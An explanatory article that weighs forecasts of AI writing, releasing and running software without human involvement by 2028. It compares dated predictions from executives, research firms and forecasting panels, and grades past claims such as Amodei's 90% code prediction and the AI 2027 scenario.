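# Will AI build and run software without people by 2028? The forecasts and the evidence

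## What is being predicted: writing, releasing and running software without people

In the past few years, AI models have taken over a large part of the work of writing software. Some executives, AI companies and forecasting groups expect AI to write, release and run most software without human involvement by 2028. Others expect AI to write the code while people keep checking it, approving it and taking responsibility for it well into the 2030s.

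This disagreement is partly real and partly a result of loose wording. "AI will do all the coding" can describe several outcomes that may arrive years apart. Knowing the steps a piece of software goes through, from when somebody wants it to when it breaks, helps distinguish them.

### How one change reaches customers

An online shop's checkout page might drop a customer's voucher whenever the customer corrects the delivery address. The fix may take a few lines of code.

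Before anyone writes those lines, someone has to decide what the page should do. Should the voucher stay on the order if the new address is in a country where the offer doesn't apply? The customer's complaint doesn't include the answer, so a product manager or an engineer chooses the behaviour they want and writes it down. This description is called the specification, and a person usually decides what goes in it.

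An engineer then edits a private copy of the code or hands the job to an agent, an AI model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a terminal, an editor or a cloud account. The agent finds the faulty lines, changes them, runs the shop's tests and tries again if they fail, so at this stage a person may only need to ask for the fix.

The author then submits the edit for review as a pull request, which shows colleagues exactly which lines would change. At Google, a change needs three approvals, according to the company's book *Software Engineering at Google*. Another engineer confirms that the code is correct and understandable, an owner of that part of the code agrees that it belongs there, and someone qualified in the programming language checks the style. One reviewer usually gives all three. Google values review more for ensuring that other engineers can understand the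 code later than for catching bugs. That reason for review weakens if people stop reading code.

Merging joins the approved edit to the shared code from which the shop builds its site. On GitHub, a service for storing code, a company can require approvals before a merge, and the rules are currently designed for human approvers. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, an approval from Copilot, GitHub's own AI, does not count towards the requirement. The person who assigned a task to Copilot cannot approve the resulting change either, so if one employee gives Copilot the voucher bug, a second employee has to approve the fix. These are settings, though, and repository owners and administrators can merge without any approval.

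The merged fix still has to reach production, the live system that customers use. The human step here has long been optional. *Continuous Delivery vs Continuous Deployment* (2010) distinguishes continuous delivery, in which any version could go live at the touch of a button, from continuous deployment, in which every change that passes the automated tests does go live. But a shop that takes card payments is subject to version 4.0.1 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which requires "documented change approval by authorized parties" for changes to production, as quoted in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.1*. Stanford's *Change control policy*, which implements the same standard, calls for that approval to be on record for each change in an audit sample.

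After release, monitoring software tracks errors and completed orders and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. In larger companies the alarm goes to a site reliability engineer, whose job is to keep live systems working and repair them when they fail. These engineers take turns being on call. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of 5 minutes for a customer-facing service and 30 minutes for a less urgent one. The engineer works out what is wrong, repairs it or calls in others, and then writes an account of the incident if it was significant. An incident takes about six hours of work on average, including the follow-up.

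Engineers have to respond quickly because reliability promises allow very little downtime. A quarter has about 130,000 minutes, so a service that promises to be available 99.99% of the time can be down for only 13 of them. Engineers call this allowance the error budget. If the voucher fix blocks every order at three in the morning and an engineer takes 5 minutes to respond, the outage has already used more than a third of the budget.

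All of this last part belongs to cloud operation, which means setting up, changing, monitoring and repairing the rented computers and services that software runs on. It is easy to leave out of a forecast about "coding", but mistakes in it reach customers.

### Five milestones that forecasts run together

A prediction that AI will take over software can mean any of these:

1. AI writes most lines of code.
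2. AI finishes whole tasks, which people then check.
3. A leading AI company would sooner give up its engineers than its coding AI.
4. Changes reach production with no human approval.
5. Cloud systems run with nobody on call.

A claim about the share of code that AI writes is the weakest of these. A company could report that AI wrote 90% of its code even if an engineer directed every edit and read every line. Finishing whole tasks is a bigger step, because the person no longer supervises the work as it happens. Gradient Institute's *AI in software engineering* describes it as a shift in which the human "delegates a task and reviews a result", so a person still has to review the voucher fix. Researchers use a separate measure, the time horizon, to track how long a task people can safely delegate. It is the length of task that an agent can complete at a stated success rate.

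The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls the third milestone the Automated Coder. It is defined by what a company would prefer, but no company has to make the choice, so one could reach the milestone, keep every engineer and never announce anything. The milestone also covers only coding, and leaves open who approves a release or who responds when software fails at night. Forecasters usually date it with a median forecast, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, which still gave even odds that the milestone would come later than that or not at all. The group has since clarified that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for instance, a government slowing it down.

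Continuous deployment already releases changes without anyone pressing a button, so removing human approval mostly means removing human review. People might still approve other things. In *AI in SRE*, an account of how Google runs its live systems, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues want engineers to approve designs, intentions and policies before an agent writes the code, while a separate AI writes the tests or reviews the output. A person would then agree what should happen to the voucher, but nobody would have to read the fix. It seems right to count the milestone as met here, because nobody approves the individual change. In *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact*, Frattini, Feldt and Lenberg (2026) describe people moving from "in" the loop to "on" the loop, where they oversee the system and deal with what it passes up to them. This is close to present practice for simple products,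 and they point to Lovable and Replit Agent, which build and update web applications from requests in ordinary language.

Running systems with nobody on call is harder to reach than it sounds. Papapanagiotou and colleagues grade the automation of operations in five levels:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond ordinary tools | Investigate, decide and repair |
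| 1 | Monitors and investigates | Choose the repair and carry it out |
| 2 | Also carries out the repair | Approve it first |
| 3 | Acts alone in well-defined situations | Handle new kinds of failure |
| 4 | Manages the whole incident, changing its plan if a repair fails | Nothing during the incident |

Google's agent, AI Operator, works at level 2 for critical operations and at level 3 for minor incidents. A company could do without a person on call only if its agent worked at level 4 for every kind of failure. Google's *On-Call* explains that escalations need a human contact until teams have automated all their operational tasks.

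The number of people on the rota doesn't fall in proportion to the number of alarms, either. Google estimates that round-the-clock cover from a single site takes at least eight engineers, with two on call at any time and each serving one week in four. If an agent dealt with nineteen alarms out of twenty, the engineers would be interrupted less often, but the company would still need somebody on call at all times for the twentieth.

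People often confuse two other kinds of claim with the five. One is about jobs. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code, thought the job title of software engineer could be gone by the end of 2026. Even if the title disappears, the same people could still review the same changes under a new one.

The other is about speed. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a worker, so 2x means the same work in half the time. Uplift can be very high for coding but modest for the whole job. If the voucher fix takes ten hours of work from complaint to release, four of them spent writing code, and AI cuts those four hours to almost nothing, the whole job still takes about six hours, an uplift of about 1.7x. The more AI speeds up the coding, the larger the share of the remaining time that goes to specification, review and release, and the stronger the pressure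 to automate those too.

### By when, and at whose company

"By 2028" can mean by the start of 2028 or by the end of it, which are about 13 and 25 months away, counting from early December 2026. A capability that doubled every six months would grow about 4.5-fold by the start of 2028 and 18-fold by the end. The accelerated case uses the later date. A forecast that says only "by 2028" needs clarification before anyone can score it.

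Where software is built and run without people matters as much as when. An AI company sets its own approval rules for much of its software, and its staff get new models first, though that head start can be short. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic was using its model Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its release on 7 April. If a typical bank lags AI companies by years, later access to models explains little of the delay.

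Rules on approval explain more. Under Article 17 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, which Advisera's *ICT change management* reproduces, financial firms must keep the functions that approve a change independent of those that request and implement it. The regulation also requires them to deal with alerts within set times "both during and outside working hours", and requires trading venues to be able to resume trading within about two hours of a disruptive incident. These provisions specify functions and results, so a bank might argue that two separate AI systems satisfy them. The bank would have to convince its supervisor, whereas an AI company changing its own internal tools would not.

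Regulation doesn't rule out fast, automated release. DORA's *Continuous delivery*, from a research programme on how organisations deliver software, says that financial firms and governments have practised continuous delivery successfully many times. It adds that continuous deployment is unsuitable for firmware and mobile apps, a limit that applies whether people or AI write the code. So "most software" will not cross any of these lines at the same time. One AI company could release software without human approval in 2027 and a typical bank could do so in the mid-2030s, so two forecasters whose dates are eight years apart could both be right if they have different organisations in mind.

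### The accelerated case and the slow case

The accelerated case is that by the end of 2028 AI will write, release and run most software with no human step, at leading companies first. Its supporters would argue roughly as follows. Writing code was the expensive part of the work, and AI has already made it cheap. Agents are still mediocre at reviewing, releasing and monitoring software, as Seldo (2026) concedes in *We are all Product Engineers now*, but nothing structural stops them from learning these jobs too. The volume of code will force the change anyway. If AI multiplies the amount of code by four or ten, people who try to read it all will end up approving things they haven't read. Ball (2026), in *What I believe about the future of software development*, goes further, expecting that people will no longer be able to find a fault in a model's code in any reasonable time. Most bugs will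 then come from asking for the wrong thing. At that point human approval will only add delay, and companies that drop it will get ahead of those that keep it. The case also has support outside AI companies. According to Human Resources Director's *All our human developers could be replaced by AI* (2026), the head of the business-software company SAP thinks human software development there may soon cease entirely.

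Ball and Seldo are more definite about the direction of change than about its timing. Ball gives no year for the end of code review, and Seldo is looking ten years ahead. Both also expect people to keep deciding what to build, so "no human step" is best read as meaning no human step after someone has made a request.

The slow case is the view that AI will write most code but people will still review, approve and answer for running systems into the 2030s. Someone can hold this view and still think that AI writes good code. MIT's *Can AI really code?* quotes a researcher who calls code completion "the easy part" and says that "the hard part is everything else". Engineers know many things about their systems that nobody has written down, including rules that an agent would need to follow. Frattini and colleagues sketch a future in which AI "engines" build software directly from requests, but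 they expect the engines to need a person's help where such knowledge runs out. They call that future "neither certain nor near", and think safety-critical systems may follow later, if at all. Errors in production also do more harm than errors in a draft, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that an AI's errors can spread further and faster than a human operator's. A careful company will therefore extend an agent's permissions gradually, after it has seen the agent succeed. Somebody also has to answer for failures, such as a broken checkout that loses customers money. Nobody can fine or dismiss a model, so companies will want a person's name on the release even after models have become better reviewers than that person.

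## Predictions still open: who expects what, and by when

Most dated predictions about AI taking over software cover the early steps, such as how much code AI will write or how many engineers will use it. Hardly anyone has predicted when changes will go live without approval or when nobody will be on call. Few of the executives, companies and analysts making these predictions have published resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether a prediction came true.

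### Writing code and finishing tasks

In April 2025 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, predicted on a podcast that AI would generate 95% of code within five years, according to Slashdot's *95% of Code Will Be AI-Generated Within Five Years, Microsoft CTO Says*. TechSpot also reported the prediction, with Scott's qualification that "authorship is still going to be human". Scott did not say how to count the code, and the amount people write could fall by much less than 95%. If AI makes the world's output of code ten times larger and people write 5% of it, they still write half as much as before.

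IBM is vaguer about numbers and says more about jobs. *AI transforms how work gets done* (2026), its roadmap for 2028, predicts that agents will write programs and patch them when unusual cases turn up. Most developers will end up supervising, "along the lines of a product manager". IBM says this will happen "over time", so it's unclear how much of the shift it expects by 2028. It also thinks some critical systems might start to exclude AI for security reasons, which would leave people running them.

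Most of the dated percentages come from Gartner, a research firm that advises corporate technology departments. In July 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that 90% of enterprise software engineers would use AI code assistants by 2028, up from less than 14% in early 2024. That would include an engineer who asks an assistant for one function a week. In May 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that more than 65% of teams using coding agents would treat their code editors as optional by 2027. This is closer to AI finishing whole tasks, because people who rarely open an editor have mostly stopped changing code by hand, but the percentage covers only teams that already use agents.

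Gartner's newest forecasts, which *Top strategic technology trends in software engineering* (Gibson, 2026) reported on 26 November, run to 2030. By then, Gartner expects custom applications built on "AI-native" platforms to make up 40% of a typical company's software portfolio, up from 2% in 2025. These platforms include agents that professional developers direct, so the forecast doesn't imply that the applications will be built without people. Gartner also expects 70% of enterprises to confine development agents to isolated test environments by 2030, up from 10% in 2026, which suggests it doesn't expect companies to let agents work without restrictions soon.

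Cost might also slow adoption. Sellers (2026), in *Gartner*, reported the firm's prediction that AI coding will cost more than an average developer's salary by 2028. Saran (2026), in *Gartner*, linked the rising bills to overuse of the tools. An expensive agent can still be worth buying if it does the work of several developers, so the comparison with one salary is weak evidence that cost will slow adoption.

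OpenAI has the most specific deadline. In an autumn 2025 livestream reported by The Information, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and more advanced AI researchers by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions. OpenAI confirmed the 2028 date, now about 15 months away, in *Research acceleration* (2026) and described an AI researcher that works "under human supervision".

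AI research involves a lot of programming, so a real automated researcher would probably come close to the Automated Coder whose arrival the AI Futures Project tries to forecast, though it wouldn't have to release anything by itself. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. It also says that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI has not published a test for the 2028 goal. It used its own measurements to declare the intern goal met, and will presumably judge this one too.

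### Ending review, and running what gets released

Ball makes the strongest claim about review, that it is "already dead". Ball means this partly as a description of current practice at companies like Amp, which makes a coding agent. But Ball also thinks that new software will take a generation to replace the old, and that some people will still have jobs writing code in ten years. Ball also expects the way large corporations work to grow further apart from the way small companies do. Someone with these views could easily bet against "most software" losing its human steps by the end of 2028.

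Laurie Voss, who publishes as Seldo, gives an order in which agents might take over software work. They have already taken over writing code, will soon take over reviewing and maintaining it, and will then move on to releasing and scaling it. People may still decide what to build and what counts as good. To ask what would be left for developers, Voss assumes that agents will take over the whole process. Voss thinks agents are poor at the later stages today and has not seen anyone use them on production bottlenecks. The forecast covers ten years, to September 2036, so it could be entirely right even if people are still approving releases in 2032.

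Futurum's *Software Lifecycle Engineering Market to Reach $226 Billion by 2030* (2026) predicts that AI will go from assisting to "running the majority of the software lifecycle". The headline number is for spending, which the research firm expects to rise from $111.1 billion in 2025 to $226 billion in 2030. Companies could spend that much and still have people approve every release.

Predictions about cloud operation are scarcer. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) oversees Kubernetes and other open-source software for running applications in the cloud. In a January blog post, CNCF (2026) predicted that agents would go from suggesting repairs to making them during 2026. An agent would find the cause of an incident, match it to a runbook (written instructions for a known kind of failure) and redirect traffic, restart a service or restore an earlier version. Engineers would set error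 budgets and handle new kinds of failure.

With less than four weeks left in the year, the prediction has come true if one company is enough, since Google's AI Operator already handles minor incidents alone. But if it means that ordinary companies leave all their known failures to agents, it almost certainly hasn't. The wording is also cautious in places (AI's role "may evolve", repair times could fall "in many scenarios"), so it is hard to show that the prediction was clearly wrong.

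A Gartner report of December 2025 comes closest to a dated, numerical forecast of unattended operation. Itential's *Gartner Predicts 2026* quotes it as forecasting that human-in-the-loop "falls to 40% in IT operations workflows by 2028", from 95% in 2025. The quotation doesn't make clear whether the 40% is a share of all operations workflows or only of those that agents run. The second reading would be much narrower, since by Gartner's estimate fewer than 5% of enterprises had agents in infrastructure operations in 2025. Even on the broader reading, the workflows without people might be mostly routine ones, such as freeing disk space, and a company would still need an on-call rota for the other 40%.

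Gartner's other forecasts for operations are about adoption:

- Gartner (2026) expects AI agents in 60% of IT operations tools by 2028.
- Itential's *Gartner® Market Guide for AI Assistants for Infrastructure as Code* quotes a prediction that 70% of enterprises will use agents by 2029 to write the code that sets up their infrastructure and to correct systems that drift from it. The starting point is under 1%.
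- IT Brief New Zealand's *Gartner names Komodor key vendor in AI SRE tooling* (2026) reports that 85% of enterprises will use AI tools for site reliability engineering by 2029, up from less than 5% in 2025.

A tool that investigates an alarm and then waits for an engineer would count towards the 85%. *AI, Autonomy, and Architects* (2026), a Gartner session on the same subject, presents such tools as a way to "augment existing teams". None of these forecasters gives a date by which a company of any size will have nobody on call.

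### Who expects people to stay in charge

Kevin Scott predicts that AI will write nearly all code, but he also expects people to keep overseeing it. In a talk on 1 June 2026, reported in Microsoft's *Five ways we’re confusing AI capability and AI reality*, he said "you're always going to have human oversight" and called autonomy "a little bit of a pipe dream". He argues that models can already do more than companies use them for, and that faster coding exposes existing delays in deployment, integration and governance, which a larger model doesn't remove. His two predictions are compatible, since AI could write 95% of code in 2030 while people oversee all of it.

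CNCF expects unattended repair, but it also expects people to keep reviewing high-risk, complex or financial decisions, because somebody has to be accountable. Phil Christianson of Xurrent, which sells software for managing IT services, is more doubtful about the near term and predicted in *Agentic AI, Realistic Expectations and the Future of IT Operations in 2026* that companies would restrict agents to basic IT tasks this year, whatever vendors promised. Looking further ahead, Rootly's *SRE 2029* predicts that AI will not replace reliability engineers, even though Rootly sells a tool that repairs known faults without waiting for approval.

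The people who buy such tools seem to agree. More than 700 chief information officers surveyed by Gartner (2025) in July 2025 expected AI alone to do 25% of IT work by 2030 and people working with AI to do the other 75%. They answered before most of the agents now in use existed, so they might give AI alone a larger share today.

These statements are at least as hard to score as the bold ones. Scott's "always" has no deadline, and "oversight" could cover anything from approving each release to reading a monthly summary. If agents did everything at a company except for one engineer checking a dashboard once a week, both sides could say they had been right.

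Set side by side, the main predictions look like this:

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Milestone | Resolution criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Scott in TechSpot, April 2025 | AI generates 95% of code | 2030 | 1, lines of code | None |
| Gartner, July 2025 | 90% of enterprise engineers use AI assistants | 2028 | None of the five | None, but a survey could settle it |
| Gartner in Itential, December 2025 | People in the loop in 40% of IT operations workflows | 2028 | Part of 5, nobody on call | None; unclear what the 40% is a share of |
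| CNCF, January 2026 | Agents repair known failures alone | End of 2026 | Part of 5, nobody on call | None |
| Gartner in IT Brief New Zealand, February 2026 | 85% of enterprises use AI tools for reliability engineering | 2029 | None of the five | None, but a survey could settle it |
| IBM, March 2026 | Most developers move to supervising | 2028 roadmap | 2, whole tasks | None |
| Gartner, May 2026 | 65% of teams with agents treat code editors as optional | 2027 | 2, whole tasks | None, but a survey could settle it |
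| Kevin Scott at Microsoft, June 2026 | People always keep oversight | None | Denies 4 and 5 | None |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 | Near 3, the Automated Coder | None published |
| Laurie Voss as Seldo, September 2026 | Agents take over the whole process | September 2036 | 4 and 5, as an assumption | None |
| Ball, September 2026 | Code review ends | None | 4, no human approval | None |

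### Panels and question sites

Forecasting panels are more careful about wording. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). The questions closest to software come from two survey rounds, which the institute describes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

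| Question | Asked | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will be the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2030? | Nov–Dec 2025 | Experts 33% | A quarter of superforecasters said 60% or more |
| When will at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees each report a value of $10 billion? | Nov–Dec 2025 | Experts 2032, superforecasters 2033, public 2031 | 5% chance by the end of 2027 in all three groups |
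| What will be the longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026? | Apr–May 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | Half an hour between groups |
| When will AI succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert 8 hours or more? | Apr–May 2026 | Experts 2030, superforecasters 2028, public 2037 | Nine years between groups |
| If most panelists agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, when will that be? | Apr–May 2026 | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 | Experts: 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |

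Two of these forecasts were soon out of date. Shortly after the first survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of fifteen hard problems on the programming test, matching the 33% that the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030. In the second survey, panelists started from a time horizon of 1.5 hours. Before that survey closed, METR, which measures these horizons, put Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Anthropic had released the model about two weeks before the survey opened, so the panel's forecast for the end of the year was roughly what a model could already do. Going from 3 hours and 6 minutes to 8 hours takes fewer than one and a half doublings, so a median of 2030 looks late.

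The panel's definition of general intelligence requires a commercially available system that outperforms a strong professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Those occupations would include reliability engineering, but AI could take over software long before it met such a broad definition. The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that general intelligence arrives before 2100, to which they give an 80% chance. Adjusting their forecasts for that 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so they don't reach even odds until some time in the 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians.

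I find no panel question about running systems without people, but the one about tiny companies comes closest.

A company with five employees cannot staff the eight-engineer rota that Google recommends for round-the-clock cover, so it would need AI agents, contractors or a cloud provider to keep its systems working. The median forecasts of 2031 to 2033 therefore give a rough indication of when a few valuable companies might routinely run their systems with very few staff.

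Experts also disagree a lot, which the medians don't show. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Some of the questions are also easy to misread. In one early round, the average expert thought 23% of panelists would pick "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. After critics pointed out that this is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording.

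Metaculus, a site where anyone can forecast, has a few related questions, mostly about jobs and opinions. *What percentage of developers in 2026 will believe that AI will eventually* concerns the share who expect AI to take over their profession completely. The estimate was 17.8% in June 2026, with 143 forecasters, and the site lists the ambiguity of "eventually" as a source of uncertainty. *What will be the global number of full time programmers working* (2024) concerns the number in 2030 as a percentage of the number in 2024. In February 2025 the median forecast was 91.5%, and the middle half ranged from 56.9% to 122%, but only 16 people had taken part. Anthony's *Reliable automatic coding of described rules by 2030?* stood at 63% in October 2024, with 108 forecasters. The figures for the last two questions are too old to be a good guide to what forecasters believe now.

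### What the forecasters stand to gain

Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a remark in The Economist that some of the grandest claims about AI "may be made with at least one eye on marketing". Most of the sources above have something to sell. OpenAI sells coding agents and needs investors to believe in its future models. Gartner sells advice, and clients who expect upheaval have more reason to buy it. CNCF's members include large cloud providers. Ball has worked on Amp, but he also sells books about writing interpreters and compilers, which would lose readers if nobody needed to understand code.

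Forecasters' interests can also favour predicting slower change. Microsoft sells coding agents, but also the identity and access controls that Scott says agents will need. IBM earns money maintaining old systems and predicts that AI will never quite eradicate them. Rootly sells to reliability engineers, who are unlikely to buy a product advertised as their replacement. Voss, who works in AI evaluation, says that deciding what "good" means is among the jobs most likely to last.

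None of this shows that a prediction is wrong. Its strength as evidence depends on how much more likely the author would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose, for illustration, that a company would announce a 2028 date with 90% probability if it were on course and 60% if it weren't. The announcement should then raise someone's estimate from 50% to 60%. If an outsider with nothing to sell would make the same forecast with probabilities of 90% and 30%, it should raise that estimate to 75%. Admissions that don't help the author, such as OpenAI's figure for how often people had to intervene, deserve extra weight for the same reason.

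Forecasters with a commercial stake are also worth listening to. OpenAI's staff see its models before anyone else, and the company can put people and computing power behind its own target. Forecasters with little commercial stake can also be wrong, as the panel's programming forecasts show, and they don't always give a date. In an international scientific assessment, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) considered it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

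Repetition can make one forecast from an interested party look like several. Cast AI used Gartner's 85% figure in a press release about its own product. Rootly cited a LinkedIn post for the figure, on a page that ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. Both uses trace back to a single Gartner estimate, which should count once.

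## Predictions already due and how they turned out

Several of the people who make forecasts for 2028 have also made shorter-range ones, and most of those deadlines have passed or are a few weeks away. The results give some idea of how far to trust the forecasts that are still open.

### How to score a prediction

Whether "AI will write 90% of the code" turned out to be right depends on whose code counts and whether to include every line a model produces or only the lines that engineers merge. Ideally the forecaster decides this in advance. The executives below mostly spoke off the cuff and didn't define their terms, so a fair grader has to try more than one reading.

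If the forecaster gave a probability, the Brier score measures how far off it was:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Each forecast scores (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if the event doesn't happen and (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it does. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, so anyone can get 0.25 by always saying 50%.

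Forecasters get the best expected score, which is the lowest, by stating the probability they believe. Suppose an executive thinks a prediction has a 70% chance of coming true. Announcing 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Announcing 95% to sound bolder gives 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025 = 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 from announcing 50%.

One result is weak evidence about a forecaster, since even a good one should see about a tenth of their 90% predictions fail. Longer records are rare. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. If partial hits count as misses, about half of the predictions came true. About 50% is therefore a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a specific one-year prediction about AI will come true, before considering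 who made it.

### Amodei's 90%

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. He added that by March 2026 it might be writing "essentially all of the code", with programmers still specifying what to build. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, also reported that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, expected "more like 20-30%" but gave no date.

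The most charitable reading of Amodei's prediction is that he meant Anthropic's own code. A month after the first deadline, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines merged across the company, and around 90% on a minority of teams. The estimate relies partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. The share would be closer to 90% if it included all useful code, even scripts run only once, but few listeners would have understood the prediction that way. Amodei nevertheless said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this to "many teams".

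Amodei gave no probability, but "three to six months" suggests a median of about four and a half months. A Redwood Research post takes this to mean roughly a 65% chance of success within six months, which gives a Brier score of 0.42 because the prediction failed. Its writer had expected the failure and estimates a lead over Amodei of a little over one bit. A one-bit lead means giving the actual outcome twice the probability that the other forecaster gave it. On these figures Amodei gave failure a 35% chance, so a sceptic who gave it 80% would be about 1.2 bits ahead.

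The twelve-month prediction was more accurate at Anthropic. In January 2026, Boris Cherny said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, Fortune (2026) reported. This is one employee's estimate, and in June Allwork.Space's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Coding Obsolete* (2026) described Anthropic as reporting only that AI generated most of its merged code. If Cherny was about right, Anthropic reached Amodei's predicted 90% less than half a year late.

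If the prediction covers all code, both parts failed. The *AI-assisted engineering Q4 impact report* from DX, a company that measures developers' productivity, put the AI share of merged code at 22% in the last quarter of 2025. DX's figure for the following quarter, when the second deadline passed, was 27.4%. These figures come mainly from companies and developers who deal with DX, but *Who is using AI to code?*, by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, reports a similar result. It estimates that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in public code in the United States, based on a classifier trained to recognise them. Six months after the prediction, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade it, and Claude gave Amodei an F.

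For a year, Krishna's 20-30% looked like the better forecast. But DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) put the share of AI-authored code at 51.9% for the second quarter of 2026. Developers report this figure themselves, and DX treats it as the share of coding work they hand to AI, so some of the jump could come from how they answer. Even so, it suggests that AI coding had not levelled off in March, when Krishna's forecast still looked right.

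There's also a case that Amodei was right if his prediction covered all new code. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), written a year after the prediction, says AI may well have been generating 90% or more of new lines by then, because people were using it to make apps and services that nobody would otherwise have written. Those projects would add a lot to the total amount of new code but little to the code that established companies merge.

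At the other extreme, RedMonk examined about 24,000 changes to 15 critical infrastructure projects in the first half of 2026 and could attribute less than 1% of the code to AI. The true share may be higher, because AI-written code often carries no mark. Amplifying (2026) found an agent's mark on 21% of a sample of 600 recent pull requests on public GitHub in August. Because these estimates differ so much, a forecast of "90% of code" that doesn't name a measurement could be judged right or wrong depending on which one is used.

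### Zuckerberg's half and Musk's end of coding

In April 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said at a company event that AI would do "maybe half the development" within a year. GeekWire reported that he was referring to Meta's work on its Llama models. He also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would write most of Meta's code within 12 to 18 months, according to heise online's *Meta-CEO Zuckerberg*. The last of these deadlines passed in October 2026.

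Briefly's *Meta is pushing employees to use AI* summarises an internal document in which one part of Meta set a target for 65% of its engineers to write more than 75% of their committed code using AI in the first half of 2026. If they met the target, and every engineer wrote about the same amount, AI would have helped people write at least 0.65 × 0.75 = 49% of that organisation's code. A manager in another group said, "We are not tracking this via metrics." In his opening remarks on Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said AI was helping teams ship products faster, but he gave no percentage.

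Zuckerberg was probably about right if "development" means code. DX's average of 51.9% across more than 400 companies suggests that a company pushing as hard as Meta could have reached half, and it would make the prediction roughly right for the industry too. He was probably wrong if "development" means the whole job, since coding may be less than half the work, as in the voucher example.

Elon Musk's prediction comes due in less than four weeks. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk* (2026) quotes him as saying that "maybe even by the end of this year" people wouldn't bother with coding because "the AI just creates the binary directly". Binary is the machine code that a processor runs. Today a program called a compiler produces it from source code, the text that programmers write and read. Allwork.Space reports that Musk made the remark at a staff meeting of xAI, his AI company.

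Some engineers, including Cherny, have already stopped writing code by hand, so Musk could claim partial success on that reading. There is little sign of AI skipping source code, at xAI or anywhere else. Amplifying attributes 136.1 million commits and pull requests on public GitHub to coding agents, and these are mostly changes to ordinary source code. A company would also have a reason to keep source code after its people stopped writing it, because people and agents can read it when something breaks. Musk's score depends on what probability he meant by "maybe". The penalty for failure will be 0.09 if he meant 30% and 0.64 if he meant 80%.

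| Prediction | Deadline | The company's own code | All code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: 90% | September 2025 | Wrong, about 50% in October | Wrong, 22% in late 2025 |
| Amodei: perhaps nearly all | March 2026 | Probably right | Wrong on merged code, 27.4% in early 2026 |
| Zuckerberg: half | April 2026 | Plausible, but Meta gave no figure | About right by June |
| Musk: no more coding, only binary | December 2026 | No sign of it | Almost certainly wrong |

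### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, is easier to grade because it contains dates and numbers. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened and expressed each result as a "pace of progress". A pace of 1x means progress is on schedule, and 0.5x means it is half as fast.

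OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months, so by this simple calculation its valuation rose at about a third of the predicted pace.

Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories before averaging them, and got overall results between 58% and 66%, which they summarise as roughly 65%. Without the grouping, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. The AI Futures Project prefers the lower result because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which would otherwise dominate the average.

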